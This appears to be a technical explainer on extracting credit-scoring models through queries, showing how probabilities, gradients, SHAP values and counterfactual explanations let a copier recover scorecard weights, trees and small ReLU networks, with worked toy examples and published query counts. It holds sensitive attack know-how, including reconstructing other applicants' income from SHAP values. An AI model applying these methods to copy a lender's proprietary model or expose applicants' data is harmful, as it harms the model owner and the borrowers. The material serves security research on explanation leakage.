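# Using Explanations to Speed Up Model Extraction: The Case of Credit Scoring

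## What is a credit-scoring model, and how can it be copied by asking it questions?

A credit-scoring model is a statistical formula that estimates how likely a person is to repay what they borrow. Model extraction means copying a model without seeing its formula. The copier sends the model inputs, records its answers, and fits a second model that gives the same answers. Lenders treat their scoring models as trade secrets, but in many countries they must tell refused applicants why they were refused. Each reason reveals some information about the formula. Since about 2018, researchers have been measuring how much this information speeds up copying, often using public credit data.

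### What the model predicts, and from what

In a report to Congress, the Federal Reserve contrasts judgmental lending, in which a loan officer decides, with credit scoring, in which the decision follows mechanically from a statistical model. Scores built on the files of the US credit bureaus (companies that collect people's borrowing records) estimate the chance that someone will fall 90 days or more behind on any obligation within the next 24 months, as John Ulzheimer explains in *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?* (2017), an article for VantageScore, which develops such scores. These scores do not estimate whether the applicant can afford the loan. A lender that builds its own model may predict a different outcome or use a shorter window.

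The inputs mostly describe the applicant's past borrowing. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's consumer guide *What is a credit score?* lists payment history, current unpaid debt, the number, type and age of loan accounts, the share of available credit in use, recent applications, and any collections, foreclosure or bankruptcy. A lender can add details from the application form, such as income. The lender then compares the estimated probability with a cut-off and approves or refuses the application.

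### Scorecards, trees and neural networks

The traditional credit-scoring model is the logistic-regression scorecard. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the intercept), and converts the sum into a probability $p$ with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. The sum is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so a sum of zero means even odds.

In a conventional scorecard, the modeller sorts each characteristic into bands and replaces the applicant's raw value with the "weight of evidence" of its band. This is the natural logarithm of a ratio, the share of all good payers who fall in the band divided by the share of all defaulters who do. A band with 20% of the good payers and 10% of the defaulters gets ln 2, about 0.69. Each characteristic adds its weight of evidence times a fitted coefficient to the score. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted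 Credit Models* (2026) points out that a band's weight of evidence does not depend on the rest of the applicant's file.

A toy scorecard will serve as the running example. It skips the bands and has two inputs, income $x_1$ and debt $x_2$, each on a scale from 0 to 10:

$$z(x)=3x_1-4x_2-5,\qquad p(x)=\sigma(z(x)).$$

The lender approves if $z(x)\ge 0$. An applicant with income 4 and debt 3 has log-odds 12 − 12 − 5 = −5, or a repayment probability of about 0.7%, and is refused. A real lender would want much better than even odds, but a stricter cut-off changes only the constant in $z(x)$. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fact to treat logistic regression as a linear classifier.

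Tree ensembles, unlike scorecards, combine many decision trees. Each tree is a sequence of threshold tests (is more than 60% of the credit limit in use? is the credit file less than two years old?) that ends in a leaf with a number attached. Boosting software such as XGBoost builds hundreds of small trees, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their numbers. The effect of debt can then depend on payment history, which a plain scorecard does not allow. The score also moves in jumps, so a small rise in income usually changes nothing unless it crosses a threshold.

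A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a non-linear step between layers. This step is commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. As the inputs change, the score follows either a smooth surface or one made of flat pieces joined at their edges. A neural network has far more weights than a scorecard.

Tree-based models tend to be the most accurate. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 classifiers in which ensembles beat logistic regression by 3 to 5 points of AUC, the probability (here in per cent) that a model ranks a random good payer above a random defaulter. According to *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026), boosted trees also consistently outperform generic neural networks on modern credit data. It is less clear which models lenders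 use. The first paper holds that nothing has displaced logistic regression in regulated retail lending, while the second calls boosted trees a strong default choice for production systems. Otto and colleagues agree with the first, arguing that banking rules on documentation and transparency favour linear models. All three forms are therefore relevant to model extraction, and they differ greatly in how easily they can be copied.

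### What counts as a copy

The owner's secret model is called the target model, $f$, and the copy is called the surrogate, $\hat f$. The decision boundary separates the inputs that lead to approval from those that lead to refusal. For the toy scorecard, it is the straight line $3x_1-4x_2=5$, which passes through the points (3, 1) and (7, 4). A copier who knows where the boundary lies can reproduce every decision without knowing how the lender arrived at the formula.

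The query budget is the number of inputs the copier can submit. It is limited because services charge per query and watch for unusual traffic. Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) note these limits in *DualCF* when they argue for attacks that need fewer queries. Many copiers also start with auxiliary data, which are records that resemble the target's usual inputs. A rival lender has records of its own past applicants, while an outsider may have only a public data set or just the list of fields on the application form.

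Researchers usually judge the result by its fidelity, the share of $N$ test inputs on which the two models give the same decision:

$$\text{fidelity}(\hat f,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\hat f(x_i)=f(x_i)\big].$$

The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes fidelity from accuracy, which it defines as agreement with the truth, here with who really repaid. Suppose the target wrongly refuses a group of reliable borrowers. A surrogate with high fidelity also refuses them, while one with high accuracy approves them. A competitor who wants to lend profitably would prefer the accurate surrogate, but someone who wants to predict or game this lender's decisions needs the one with high fidelity. The strictest form of fidelity is what Jagielski and colleagues call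 functional equivalence, where the two models agree on every possible input. Their internal weights may still differ, since many different neural networks compute the same function.

A fidelity figure means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on. If the copier draws points evenly from the toy scorecard's 10-by-10 square, only 26% of them lie on the approval side, so a worthless surrogate that refuses everybody still agrees with the scorecard 74% of the time. Agreement on realistic applicants can also differ from agreement on random points, many of which don't correspond to any real person. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which made extraction a practical concern for commercial prediction services, reported both kinds of agreement.

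### What a service may return

The simplest answer to a query is one word, approved or refused. Some services add the probability. Others add an explanation, and these explanations differ widely in what they contain. In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) object to calling all these services "black boxes", because a service can hide its weights completely and still reveal something nearly as useful.

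A gradient lists how fast the output changes as each input changes. For the toy scorecard's log-odds, the gradient is (3, −4) at every point, which are the model's weights. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues showed in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) that gradients also quickly reveal more complicated models.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which splits the difference between an applicant's score and the average score into one contribution per input. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, so each input gets its average effect on the score over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed. With a linear model and independent inputs, an input's contribution is its weight times its value minus its mean, or weight × (value − mean). If the average toy applicant has income 5 and debt 2, the average log-odds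 are 2. The refused applicant at (4, 3) then gets −3 for income and −4 for debt, which brings the log-odds to 2 − 3 − 4 = −5.

LIME produces a similar list of numbers by a different method. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate many altered versions of one input and collect the model's output for each. They then fit a small linear model to these outputs, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original, and use its coefficients as the explanation. LIME is therefore a limited form of model extraction that approximates the credit-scoring model only for inputs similar to one applicant's.

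A counterfactual is a nearby input that would have received the other decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example of a bank that refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have secured the loan. Which inputs count as nearby depends on how distance is measured. By straight-line distance, the closest approved point to (4, 3) on the toy scorecard is (4.6, 2.2), which has a little more income and a little less debt. If only income may change, it has to rise to about 5.67.

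Reason codes are the form of explanation most American borrowers see. They are short, standard statements of the main factors behind a score. *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?*, on myFICO, the consumer site of the score developer FICO, explains that they are listed in order of influence. A reseller's list, Xactus' *FICO® Classic Reason Codes* (2025), includes "Proportion of revolving balances to total balances is too high" and notes that people often see up to four codes. Because the codes rank factors without giving amounts, they are much coarser than the other explanations. FICO publishes its own list partly as a reference for lenders that must give reasons for a refusal.

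### Copying a scorecard from its probabilities

None of these explanations is necessary if the service returns exact probabilities and the model is linear. Each probability converts back into log-odds, and each log-odds value is one linear equation in the unknown weights $w$ and intercept $b$. A model with $d$ inputs has $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ suitable queries settle it. For the toy scorecard that means three, for example at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1):

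$$\begin{aligned}
b &= \ln\tfrac{0.00669}{0.99331} = -5\\
w_1+b &= \ln\tfrac{0.11920}{0.88080} = -2\\
w_2+b &= \ln\tfrac{0.0001234}{0.9998766} = -9
\end{aligned}$$

So $w_1=3$ and $w_2=-4$. Any three points will work if they do not lie on one line, and the copier can choose them all in advance. The method needs the probabilities to several digits. If the service rounded the first one to 1%, the copier would calculate an intercept of about −4.6.

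Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on logistic regressions they had trained on various public data sets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the targets on every input tested. They stress that the number of queries does not depend on how much data the owner used. A model with twenty inputs can be copied with 21 queries, even though the lender may have paid for millions of repayment histories to train it.

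Real scorecards divide inputs into bands, which makes them harder to copy, but the same paper includes an experiment on a similar model. Amazon's prediction service at the time split each numeric input into bands before fitting a logistic regression, much as a scorecard does. The researchers varied one input at a time and noted where the output changed, which gave them the edges of the bands. They could then solve the equations as before. For a model that predicted income from US census data, the whole procedure took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. The extra queries were mostly used to locate the bands.

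### Copying it from yes-or-no answers

If the service returns only the decision, the copier has no equations to solve and must search for the decision boundary. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) shows how to do this for linear classifiers. It considers spam filters, where the adversary learns the weights in order to find a message that will get past the filter with few changes.

Their method starts from one approved and one refused input, such as (8, 1) and (4, 3) on the toy scorecard. The copier changes the approved input into the refused one, one feature at a time. Lowering income to 4 gives (4, 1), which the lender still approves. Raising debt to 3 then flips the decision, so debt has a negative weight. Multiplying all the weights and the intercept by the same positive number leaves every decision unchanged, so the copier can set the debt weight to −1.

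Next comes a binary search. With income fixed at 4, the copier tries debt 2 (refused), 1.5 (approved), 1.75 (approved) and so on, halving the interval each time, until the boundary is pinned down near 1.75. Adding one unit of debt leads to (4, 2.75), a point exactly one debt unit on the wrong side. The copier now raises income until the answer flips again, which happens at about 5.33. An income rise of 1.33 offsets one unit of debt, so the income weight is 1/1.33 = 0.75. The intercept follows from the boundary point (4, 1.75), and the surrogate approves if

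$$0.75x_1-x_2-1.25\ge 0.$$

Multiplying this by four gives the target. The copier needs about twenty queries instead of three to get roughly two correct decimals, and still does not know the factor of four, so the surrogate reproduces the target's decisions but not its probabilities.

For a model with more inputs, the copier repeats the last search once per feature, and each extra digit of precision takes only a few more queries. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average to make the method work on their logistic regressions, fifty times as many as with probabilities, so withholding the probability slows copying but does not stop it. They needed fewer queries with a less exact strategy, in which they queried random points, fitted a surrogate, queried points near the surrogate's boundary, and refitted it. This gave more than 99% agreement with the original model after 827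 queries on average.

The search depends on inputs that the copier can vary continuously. Lowd and Meek proved that with yes-or-no features (owns a home, has a past bankruptcy), it is NP-complete even to determine whether a given feature can ever change the decision, so no fast general method is known. Credit applications include both kinds of input, so the query count for continuous inputs does not apply to every field on the form, though this worst-case result does not show how hard the average scorecard is to copy.

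### A credit tree on BigML, and what came after

Decision trees can't be copied by solving equations, because their output is constant within each leaf. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the probability to identify which leaf a query had reached. They trained a tree on German Credit, a public data set of 1,000 loan applicants, offered it for paid queries on the prediction service BigML, and attacked it from a second account. Of the tree's 26 leaves, 24 had a unique combination of decision and confidence value. The researchers varied one input at a time and watched for a change in this combination, which let them find the thresholds around each leaf before moving on to its neighbours. They recovered the tree's tests exactly in 1,722 queries.

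A variant needed 1,150 queries. It left some inputs blank, and BigML then returned the value at the point inside the tree where the missing input was needed, along with a list of the features used so far. Because that list is a rudimentary explanation, 1,722 is the fairer number for extraction from predictions alone. Both numbers are larger than the number of people in the data set. No lender lost anything, because the target was the researchers' own model.

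Neural networks take even more queries to copy. In the same paper, a small one with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, each returning five class probabilities, before the copy agreed with it on 99.96% of held-out cases. Jagielski and colleagues later recovered the weights of two-layer ReLU networks directly from their outputs, but they also proved that copying some networks through queries is infeasible. A network's output can be nonzero only in a tiny region of the input space, and a copier who never queries that region cannot know it is there. A lender's rule that applies to one rare combination of circumstances would be hard to copy for the same reason. Much of the later work has tried to choose queries better, and *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists the use of explanations among the newer ways to raise fidelity.

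### The credit data that researchers use

German Credit is too small for most purposes, and experiments on explanations and credit models have relied more on three larger public datasets. FICO released HELOC, a set of anonymised applications for home equity lines of credit, for a 2018 competition on explainable models. Give Me Some Credit comes from a 2011 Kaggle contest. Default of Credit Card Clients covers cardholders in Taiwan in 2005.

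| Data set | Records | Inputs | Bad outcome | Share with bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | classed as a bad credit risk | 30% |
| HELOC | 10,459 | 23 | 90 days late within 24 months | 52% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 10 | 90 days late within two years | 7% |
| Default of Credit Card Clients | 30,000 | 23 | default in the following month | 22% |

The researchers train a target model on part of such a set and then try to copy it, often using another part as auxiliary data. The last column matters for interpreting their results. A target trained on Give Me Some Credit without rebalancing, and with a cut-off at even odds, approves nearly everyone, so a surrogate that always answers "approved" would score above 90% fidelity without having learned anything. On HELOC, where good and bad outcomes are almost equally common, that surrogate would match only about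 half of the target's decisions.

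## How do gradients and feature attributions give away a model's weights?

A yes-or-no decision is one bit, so a copier who sees only decisions can at best halve the remaining possibilities with each query. This is why copying the toy scorecard from its decisions took about twenty queries. A probability gives the copier an equation, and the gradient of a model with $d$ inputs gives $d$ numbers, one fewer than the number of unknowns in a linear scorecard.

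### A scorecard from one gradient

Suppose the lender's service returns the probability of repayment together with its gradient. The slope of the sigmoid is $p(1-p)$, so by the chain rule

$$\nabla p(x)=p(x)\,\big(1-p(x)\big)\,w.$$

Each entry of the gradient is a weight multiplied by the same factor, which the copier can calculate from the probability. For the refused applicant at (4, 3), the probability is 0.00669 and the factor is 0.00665. The service returns the gradient (0.01994, −0.02659), and dividing it by the factor gives the two weights, (3, −4). The probability converts to log-odds of −5, and the weighted inputs add up to 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0, so the intercept is −5.

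This takes one query instead of three, and it would still take one if the scorecard had 200 inputs. Milli and colleagues do the same calculation for a one-layer image model with 784 pixel inputs and no intercept, which takes one query with a gradient and 784 without. The copier sends fewer requests but receives just as much information, because the single response contains 784 numbers. For this reason, Oksuz and colleagues warn that "one query" is not a consistent unit across studies. One request may return a long vector, or it may make the server evaluate the model many times to produce a short one. But if a lender charges by the request or limits the number of requests, the copier still benefits from the full 784-fold reduction.

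A service that returns the gradient with only the decision reveals slightly less. The copier can no longer calculate the factor, but the ratio of the gradient's entries, 3 to −4, still determines the slope of the decision boundary. The copier then needs only the boundary's position, which a binary search along one line finds in about ten queries, regardless of the number of inputs.

### SHAP values take two queries

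Recovering the weights from SHAP values takes a little more work. For the log-odds of a linear model with independent inputs, each SHAP value is $\phi_i(x)=w_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, and the copier may not know $\mu_i$, the input's mean in the background data (the records that the SHAP software uses for comparison). Suppose the mean income is 6, rather than the 5 used earlier, and the mean debt is still 2. The applicant at (4, 3) then gets 3 × (4 − 6) = −6 for income and −4 × (3 − 2) = −4 for debt. A copier who doesn't know the means can't work out the weights from these values alone. The −6 could come from a weight of 3 and an income two units below the mean, or from a weight of 6 and an income one unit below it.

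A second query removes the means. The approved applicant at (8, 1) gets +6 and +4, and the copier divides the change in each SHAP value by the change in the input:

$$w_1=\frac{6-(-6)}{8-4}=3,\qquad w_2=\frac{4-(-4)}{1-3}=-4.$$

Two queries are enough to recover the weights for any number of inputs, as long as every input differs between them. The intercept again follows from the probability. If the service withholds the probability but gives the base value, which is the average log-odds (here 5), the intercept can still be found, because the base value and the SHAP values add up to the applicant's log-odds: 5 − 6 − 4 = −5. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. Their formula for linear models sets the base value equal to the intercept, which is right only if every input has a mean of zero. In the toy example, the base value is 5 and the intercept is −5.

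Once the copier has the weights, they can also calculate the means, which describe the average person in the lender's background data. The SHAP value of −6 for an income of 4 implies a mean income of 4 + 6/3 = 6. With the weights and means, anyone who gets hold of another applicant's SHAP values can calculate that applicant's income and debt. Oksuz and colleagues describe work in which Toma and Kikuchi show exact reconstruction of this kind for linear regression.

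The method also works on banded scorecards, because they add up one contribution per characteristic. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) proves that SHAP values recover any model that is a sum of separate curves, one per input. The proof requires either independent inputs or the "interventional" version of SHAP, which fills in missing inputs from the background data regardless of the inputs that are present. Each query to a banded scorecard therefore reveals the points for one band of every characteristic, up to a constant. If a scorecard has twenty characteristics with at most eight bands each, a copier who knows where the bands begin and end can read the whole table in eight queries by moving every characteristic to its next band each time.

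### What spoils the calculation

The calculation depends on which output the lender explains. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that, for a logistic model, the Shapley values of the log-odds, the probability and the decision can disagree. On the toy scorecard, raising income from 4 to 8 always adds 12 to the log-odds, but it raises the probability from 0.7% to 99.9% for someone with a debt of 3 and from 95% to nearly 100% for someone with a debt of 1. Each SHAP value for the probability depends on all the inputs, so subtracting one from another no longer isolates a weight. A copier who also has the base value can still add it to the SHAP values to get the probability, and then solve the ordinary equations with $d+1$ queries.

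Correlated inputs make the two-query method inaccurate under Lundberg and Lee's original definition, which estimates a missing input from the ones that are present. Suppose that each extra unit of income goes with half a unit of extra debt on average, and vice versa. Some of the effect of debt shows up under income. The applicant at (4, 3) gets attributions of −4.75 and −5.25 instead of −6 and −4, and the two-query method returns weights of about 2.4 and −5.3. The values still sum to the right total, so the copier can again fall back on $d+1$ queries. The problem may not arise in practice, because Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, approximates the interventional version.

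Kernel SHAP usually estimates attributions by running a regression on combinations of present and missing inputs. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) notes that the result is exact if the software uses every combination, but twenty inputs have over a million, so it normally uses a sample. If a scorecard is a plain sum, the regression fits perfectly, and a modest sample gives the same answer as the full set. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* tested the default software on an additive model and found that its values lay almost exactly on the true curve. Sampling error affects models with interactions, though a copier can reduce random error by averaging repeated queries.

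Rounding causes larger errors with gradients than with SHAP values. Rounded to two decimals, the gradient at (4, 3) is (0.02, −0.03), so one unit of income appears to offset 0.67 units of debt instead of 0.75. The copier can avoid most of this error by querying close to the cut-off, where the gradient is about (0.75, −1.00). If the service reports an exact gradient but rounds the probability to 1%, the copier gets weights of 2.0 and −2.7 and an intercept of −4.6, which give the boundary the right slope but misplace it by about 0.6 units of income. Rounding matters less for SHAP values because the copier can compare two inputs that lie far apart. If income and debt both change by 10 units, even SHAP values rounded to whole numbers give each weight to within 0.1.

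Interactions between features are a more serious obstacle. If debt counts double for people who recently missed a payment, it has no single weight to recover, and its SHAP value also depends on payment history. Gradients fail completely on decision trees and boosted trees because the scores are constant between thresholds, which makes the gradient zero wherever it exists. Neural networks fall in between because their gradients vary from input to input, but in a regular way.

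### Recovering a small neural network exactly

Milli and colleagues exploit this regularity in a network with one hidden layer of $h$ ReLU units:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i\,\max(A_i\cdot x,\;0).$$

Each unit has a vector $A_i$ of $d$ input weights and one output weight $w_i$. It is active on one side of a flat boundary, where $A_i\cdot x$ is positive, and contributes nothing on the other side. These boundaries cut the space of inputs into cells. Within a cell, the same units are active everywhere, so the network is linear and its gradient is constant, equal to the sum of $w_iA_i$ over the active units.

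A network with two units shows how a copier can take such a sum apart. Let

$$f(x)=2\max(x_1-x_2,\,0)-3\max(2x_2-x_1,\,0),$$

and hold income at 4 while debt rises:

| Debt, with income at 4 | Active units | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| below 2 | first | (2, −2) |
| between 2 and 4 | both | (5, −8) |
| above 4 | second | (3, −6) |

The copier knows none of this in advance, and starts by querying debts of 0 and 6. The gradients differ, so at least one boundary lies between them. The gradient at the midpoint, 3, differs from the one at 0, so there is a boundary in the lower half. The copier keeps halving the interval until it locates the boundary at a debt of 2. The gradient changes there by (3, −6), which is the second unit's input weights (−1, 2) times its output weight of −3. The copier then searches higher debts and finds another change, of (−2, 2), at 4. This change comes from the first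 unit, with the sign reversed because that unit switches off there.

The copier can't tell from a change alone whether a unit switched off or a unit facing the other way switched on. The term $2\max(x_2-x_1,0)$ would have produced the same change of (−2, 2). Each of the two units could face either way, so there are four possible networks, which would return 8, −4, 0 and −12 for an income of 4 and no debt. The real network returns 8, so the copier can tell which of the four is right. In general, Milli and colleagues query $2h$ suitable points and solve $2h$ linear equations for the signs.

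Their algorithm runs $h$ binary searches, one per hidden unit, along a single randomly chosen line. It provably finds a functionally equivalent network with probability at least $1-\delta$, using on the order of $h\log(h/\delta)$ queries. The logarithm comes from the binary searches, which must be fine enough to separate neighbouring boundaries. If two boundaries lie too close together, the algorithm can fail, but the copier then knows that it has failed.

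Without gradients, a copier needs on the order of $dh$ queries, because the network has $dh+h$ parameters and each output is one number. The paper also adapts its own algorithm to this setting by having the copier estimate each gradient by changing the inputs slightly, one at a time, which takes about $d$ extra queries. Gradient explanations therefore reduce the number of queries by a factor of about $d$, the number of inputs. Images have hundreds or thousands of inputs, whereas HELOC has 23 and Give Me Some Credit has 10, so in theory the reduction should be much smaller for credit models.

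The guarantee also has conditions that a lender's network might not meet. The vectors $A_i$ must be linearly independent, so the network can't have more hidden units than inputs, which limits a network trained on HELOC to 23 units. The network must have one hidden layer and no intercepts, and the gradients must be exact. The copier also has to query points in every direction from the origin, including the negatives of other query points, and an application form would reject many of these. If the output passes through a sigmoid, the copier could undo it as with the scorecard. Milli and colleagues left open whether a similar result holds for networks with more layers.

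### Training a surrogate on gradients

For larger networks, Milli and colleagues gave up exact recovery and trained a surrogate. Besides matching it to the target's outputs, they penalised it for having the wrong slope at each queried input:

$$\ell(x)=\big\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla\hat f(x)\big\|^2+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{out}}(x).$$

The first term measures the mismatch between the gradients of the target and the surrogate, the second measures the mismatch between their outputs, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. A surrogate that matches the target's gradient and output at one point tends to be accurate nearby too, so the copier needs fewer points. The surrogate can have any architecture with usable gradients, which rules out ordinary decision trees.

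The experiments used two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects). The researchers trained target models on 40,000 or 50,000 images and gave the copier 10,000 others without labels. On MNIST, a surrogate for a convolutional network (the usual type for images) needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only outputs. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of network took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000 output-only queries. For two much larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients cut the queries needed to reach 75% accuracy by a factor of about ten. These 2018 results are for accuracy on the true labels rather than fidelity to the target.

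Two follow-up experiments more closely resemble an outsider copying a lender's model. In one, the copier did not know the target's architecture. Gradients still helped in most cases, especially if the surrogate was more complex than the target, but they helped very little when a ResNet-18 surrogate copied a VGG11 target. In the other, the copier had no auxiliary data and queried the target with random noise, which widened the gap between copying with and without gradients. The surrogate of the MNIST convolutional network reached 84% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but only 71% after 10,000 queries without gradients. A copier with no realistic applicant data to submit may therefore gain more from gradients than a rival bank with its own records.

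Milli and colleagues also tested whether SmoothGrad makes a model harder to copy. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients, which makes image explanations less speckled. It made practically no difference to how easily the model could be copied. For a linear scorecard explained in log-odds, it could make none at all, because the gradient is the same for every input and averaging doesn't change it.

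### Letting gradients choose the queries

*MEGEX* (2021) uses gradients for a different purpose, in an attack that needs no auxiliary data. The copier trains two networks together. A generator produces inputs on which the surrogate's and target's outputs differ, and the surrogate learns to match the target's outputs on those inputs. To improve the generator, the copier has to know how a small change in the input would change that difference, which depends on the gradients of both models. The copier can calculate the surrogate's gradient directly, but normally has to estimate the target's by querying many slightly altered versions of the input. If the service returns the gradient as an explanation, the copier doesn't need those extra queries.

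Oksuz and colleagues report that the attack reached 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2.5 million queries when it used gradients, and that the version without explanations needed eight times as many, 20 million. With 20 million queries, the gradient version reached nearly 92%. No one could submit even 2.5 million loan applications unnoticed, but a tabular model with twenty inputs would presumably take far fewer queries to copy than an image classifier.

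In a later paper with the same title, Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022) tested processed gradients and got a less alarming result than Milli and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, where the target was 95.5% accurate, the surrogate reached only about 40 to 60% with SmoothGrad. It did no better with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. On Fashion-MNIST, an easier dataset of clothing images, SmoothGrad gave almost no protection. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, every variant worked about equally well, including one with an untrained generator, so the explanation may have contributed nothing there.

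The results on SmoothGrad probably conflict because the two attacks use the gradient differently. Milli and colleagues trained their surrogate on real images and used the gradients as additional targets, so a slightly blurred gradient was still informative. In the data-free attack, errors in the gradient cause the generator to produce less useful queries. Miura and colleagues conclude that harder tasks require more accurate gradients. A scorecard is one of the easier targets, and Integrated Gradients would not protect it either. For a linear model, each Integrated Gradients value is the weight times the input's distance from the blank input. SHAP values have the same form, so two queries again reveal the weights.

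### Training a surrogate to match attributions

Many services return an attribution that is neither a gradient nor an exact SHAP value. A copier can still use it as an extra training target by computing the same kind of explanation for the surrogate and penalising the difference. The gains are smaller than with raw gradients. In a 2022 image experiment by Yan and colleagues, adding explanations to the training raised the surrogate's accuracy by 1.25 points on MNIST, 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST, 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.5 on CIFAR-100. Oksuz and colleagues, who report the result, consider it one of the cleaner comparisons because the rest of the design stayed the same. The gains on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST may be small because a surrogate trained on predictions alone already did well on these easier sets.

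*How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (Ma, Feng et al., 2025) applies the idea to graph neural networks, which classify molecules by their atoms and bonds. The target returns an importance score for each atom. Explanation methods use different scales, so the surrogate learns to rank the atoms in the same order as the target instead of matching its scores. The copier also makes new training examples without further queries, by deleting or rewiring unimportant atoms and assuming that the target's answer would stay the same.

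On NCI109, a collection of about 4,000 molecules, this raised fidelity from 74% to 86% when the target used the same explanation method as the surrogate. The gain fell to between 3 and 4 points when the target used either of two quite different explainers, and to about 4 points when it used plain gradients. So a copier benefits most when it knows which explanation method the lender uses. These gains come from both the matching and the extra training examples, but removing the matching lowered the surrogate's fidelity more than removing the examples did.

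The same paper tests Milli and colleagues' method for comparison, and it barely beat training on predictions alone, at 75.7% against 74.4% on NCI109. This is weak evidence against gradient matching, because the target returned importance scores, not gradients. It does show that the hundredfold savings reported in 2018 do not carry over to every explanation that gives one number per input.

The most recent evidence on tabular models concerns a still weaker use of attributions, which is to choose which inputs to vary in the next query. AUTOLYCUS, an attack by Oksuz and colleagues, uses LIME or SHAP to make this choice. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the SHAP ranking with a random choice of inputs and found no overall loss of fidelity across six data sets and five types of model, including logistic regression. They did not test other uses of the SHAP values. The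 two-query calculation, for example, needs the values themselves, whereas the ranking keeps only the order of the inputs' influence.

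## How many counterfactual explanations does it take to recover a linear scorecard?

One counterfactual is sometimes enough to recover a linear model's whole rule, even though it contains no weights or slopes. Wang and colleagues note that some earlier work, including the paper by Wachter and colleagues, held that a counterfactual does not convey the model's internal logic because it concerns a single input, but this can be badly wrong for a linear model. Whether one counterfactual is enough depends mostly on how the service measures distance.

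### The closest approved applicant

Otto and colleagues define the counterfactual of an input $x$ as the solution of an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\neq f(x).$$

The bars stand for whichever distance the service has chosen. Under straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the answer for the refused toy applicant at (4, 3) was (4.6, 2.2). The shortest route from a point to a line meets the line at a right angle, and the weights of a linear model also point at right angles to its decision boundary. The change, (0.6, −0.8), is therefore proportional to the weights, (3, −4). The boundary has to pass through the new point, where 0.6 × 4.6 − 0.8 × 2.2 = 1, so the surrogate approves if

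$$0.6x_1-0.8x_2\ge 1.$$

This is the target's rule divided by five. The calculation is the same for 200 inputs as for two. The copier can reproduce the target's decisions but not its probabilities, as with Lowd and Meek's much longer search.

Otto and colleagues prove that one counterfactual is enough for any distance that is differentiable away from zero. A ball that grows around the refused applicant until it reaches the counterfactual touches the decision boundary there but can't cross it, because then a closer approved point would exist. If the ball is smooth, only one flat surface can touch it at that point without cutting into it, so that surface must be the boundary. The copier finds it by calculating the gradient of the distance function at $x'-x$, which for Euclidean distance is the change divided by its length. The method fails only if the applicant was already on the boundary.

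### Distances with corners

Another common choice is the L1 distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes. One unit of debt moves the toy log-odds by 4 and one unit of income moves them by 3, so the smallest change that gains approval is to debt alone, and the service returns (4, 1.75). Advice to change one input is easier to follow than advice to adjust every input slightly, and Wang and colleagues mention methods that penalise changes to many features for this reason.

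An L1 "ball" is a diamond, and here it touches the boundary at a corner. Many lines can pass through a corner without cutting into the diamond, so the copier learns only one point on the boundary and that no weight is larger than the weight on debt. Lowd and Meek's method found the same point, (4, 1.75), by a binary search on debt, so an L1 counterfactual saves the copier that search.

A second applicant gives the copier enough information to recover the line. For an applicant at (2, 3), the service returns (2, 0.25). The line through this point and the first counterfactual, (4, 1.75), rises by 1.5 units of debt over 2 units of income, so its slope is 0.75, the same as the target's. The second applicant must have a different income from the first. Someone at (4, 5) would have received (4, 1.75) again, because under L1 the service tells everybody to change only their debt.

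Otto and colleagues similarly prove that, for every distance, one direction of change leads to a closest counterfactual from any starting point. Their algorithm finds this direction with its first query. It then builds a set of $d$ independent directions that includes the first one, treats each as an applicant, and asks for the counterfactuals. The answers are independent points on the boundary, so the copier can solve for the weights with linear equations. This takes $d+1$ queries in total, including for the distance that measures only the largest single change, under which the counterfactual for (4, 3) is about (4.71, 2.29).

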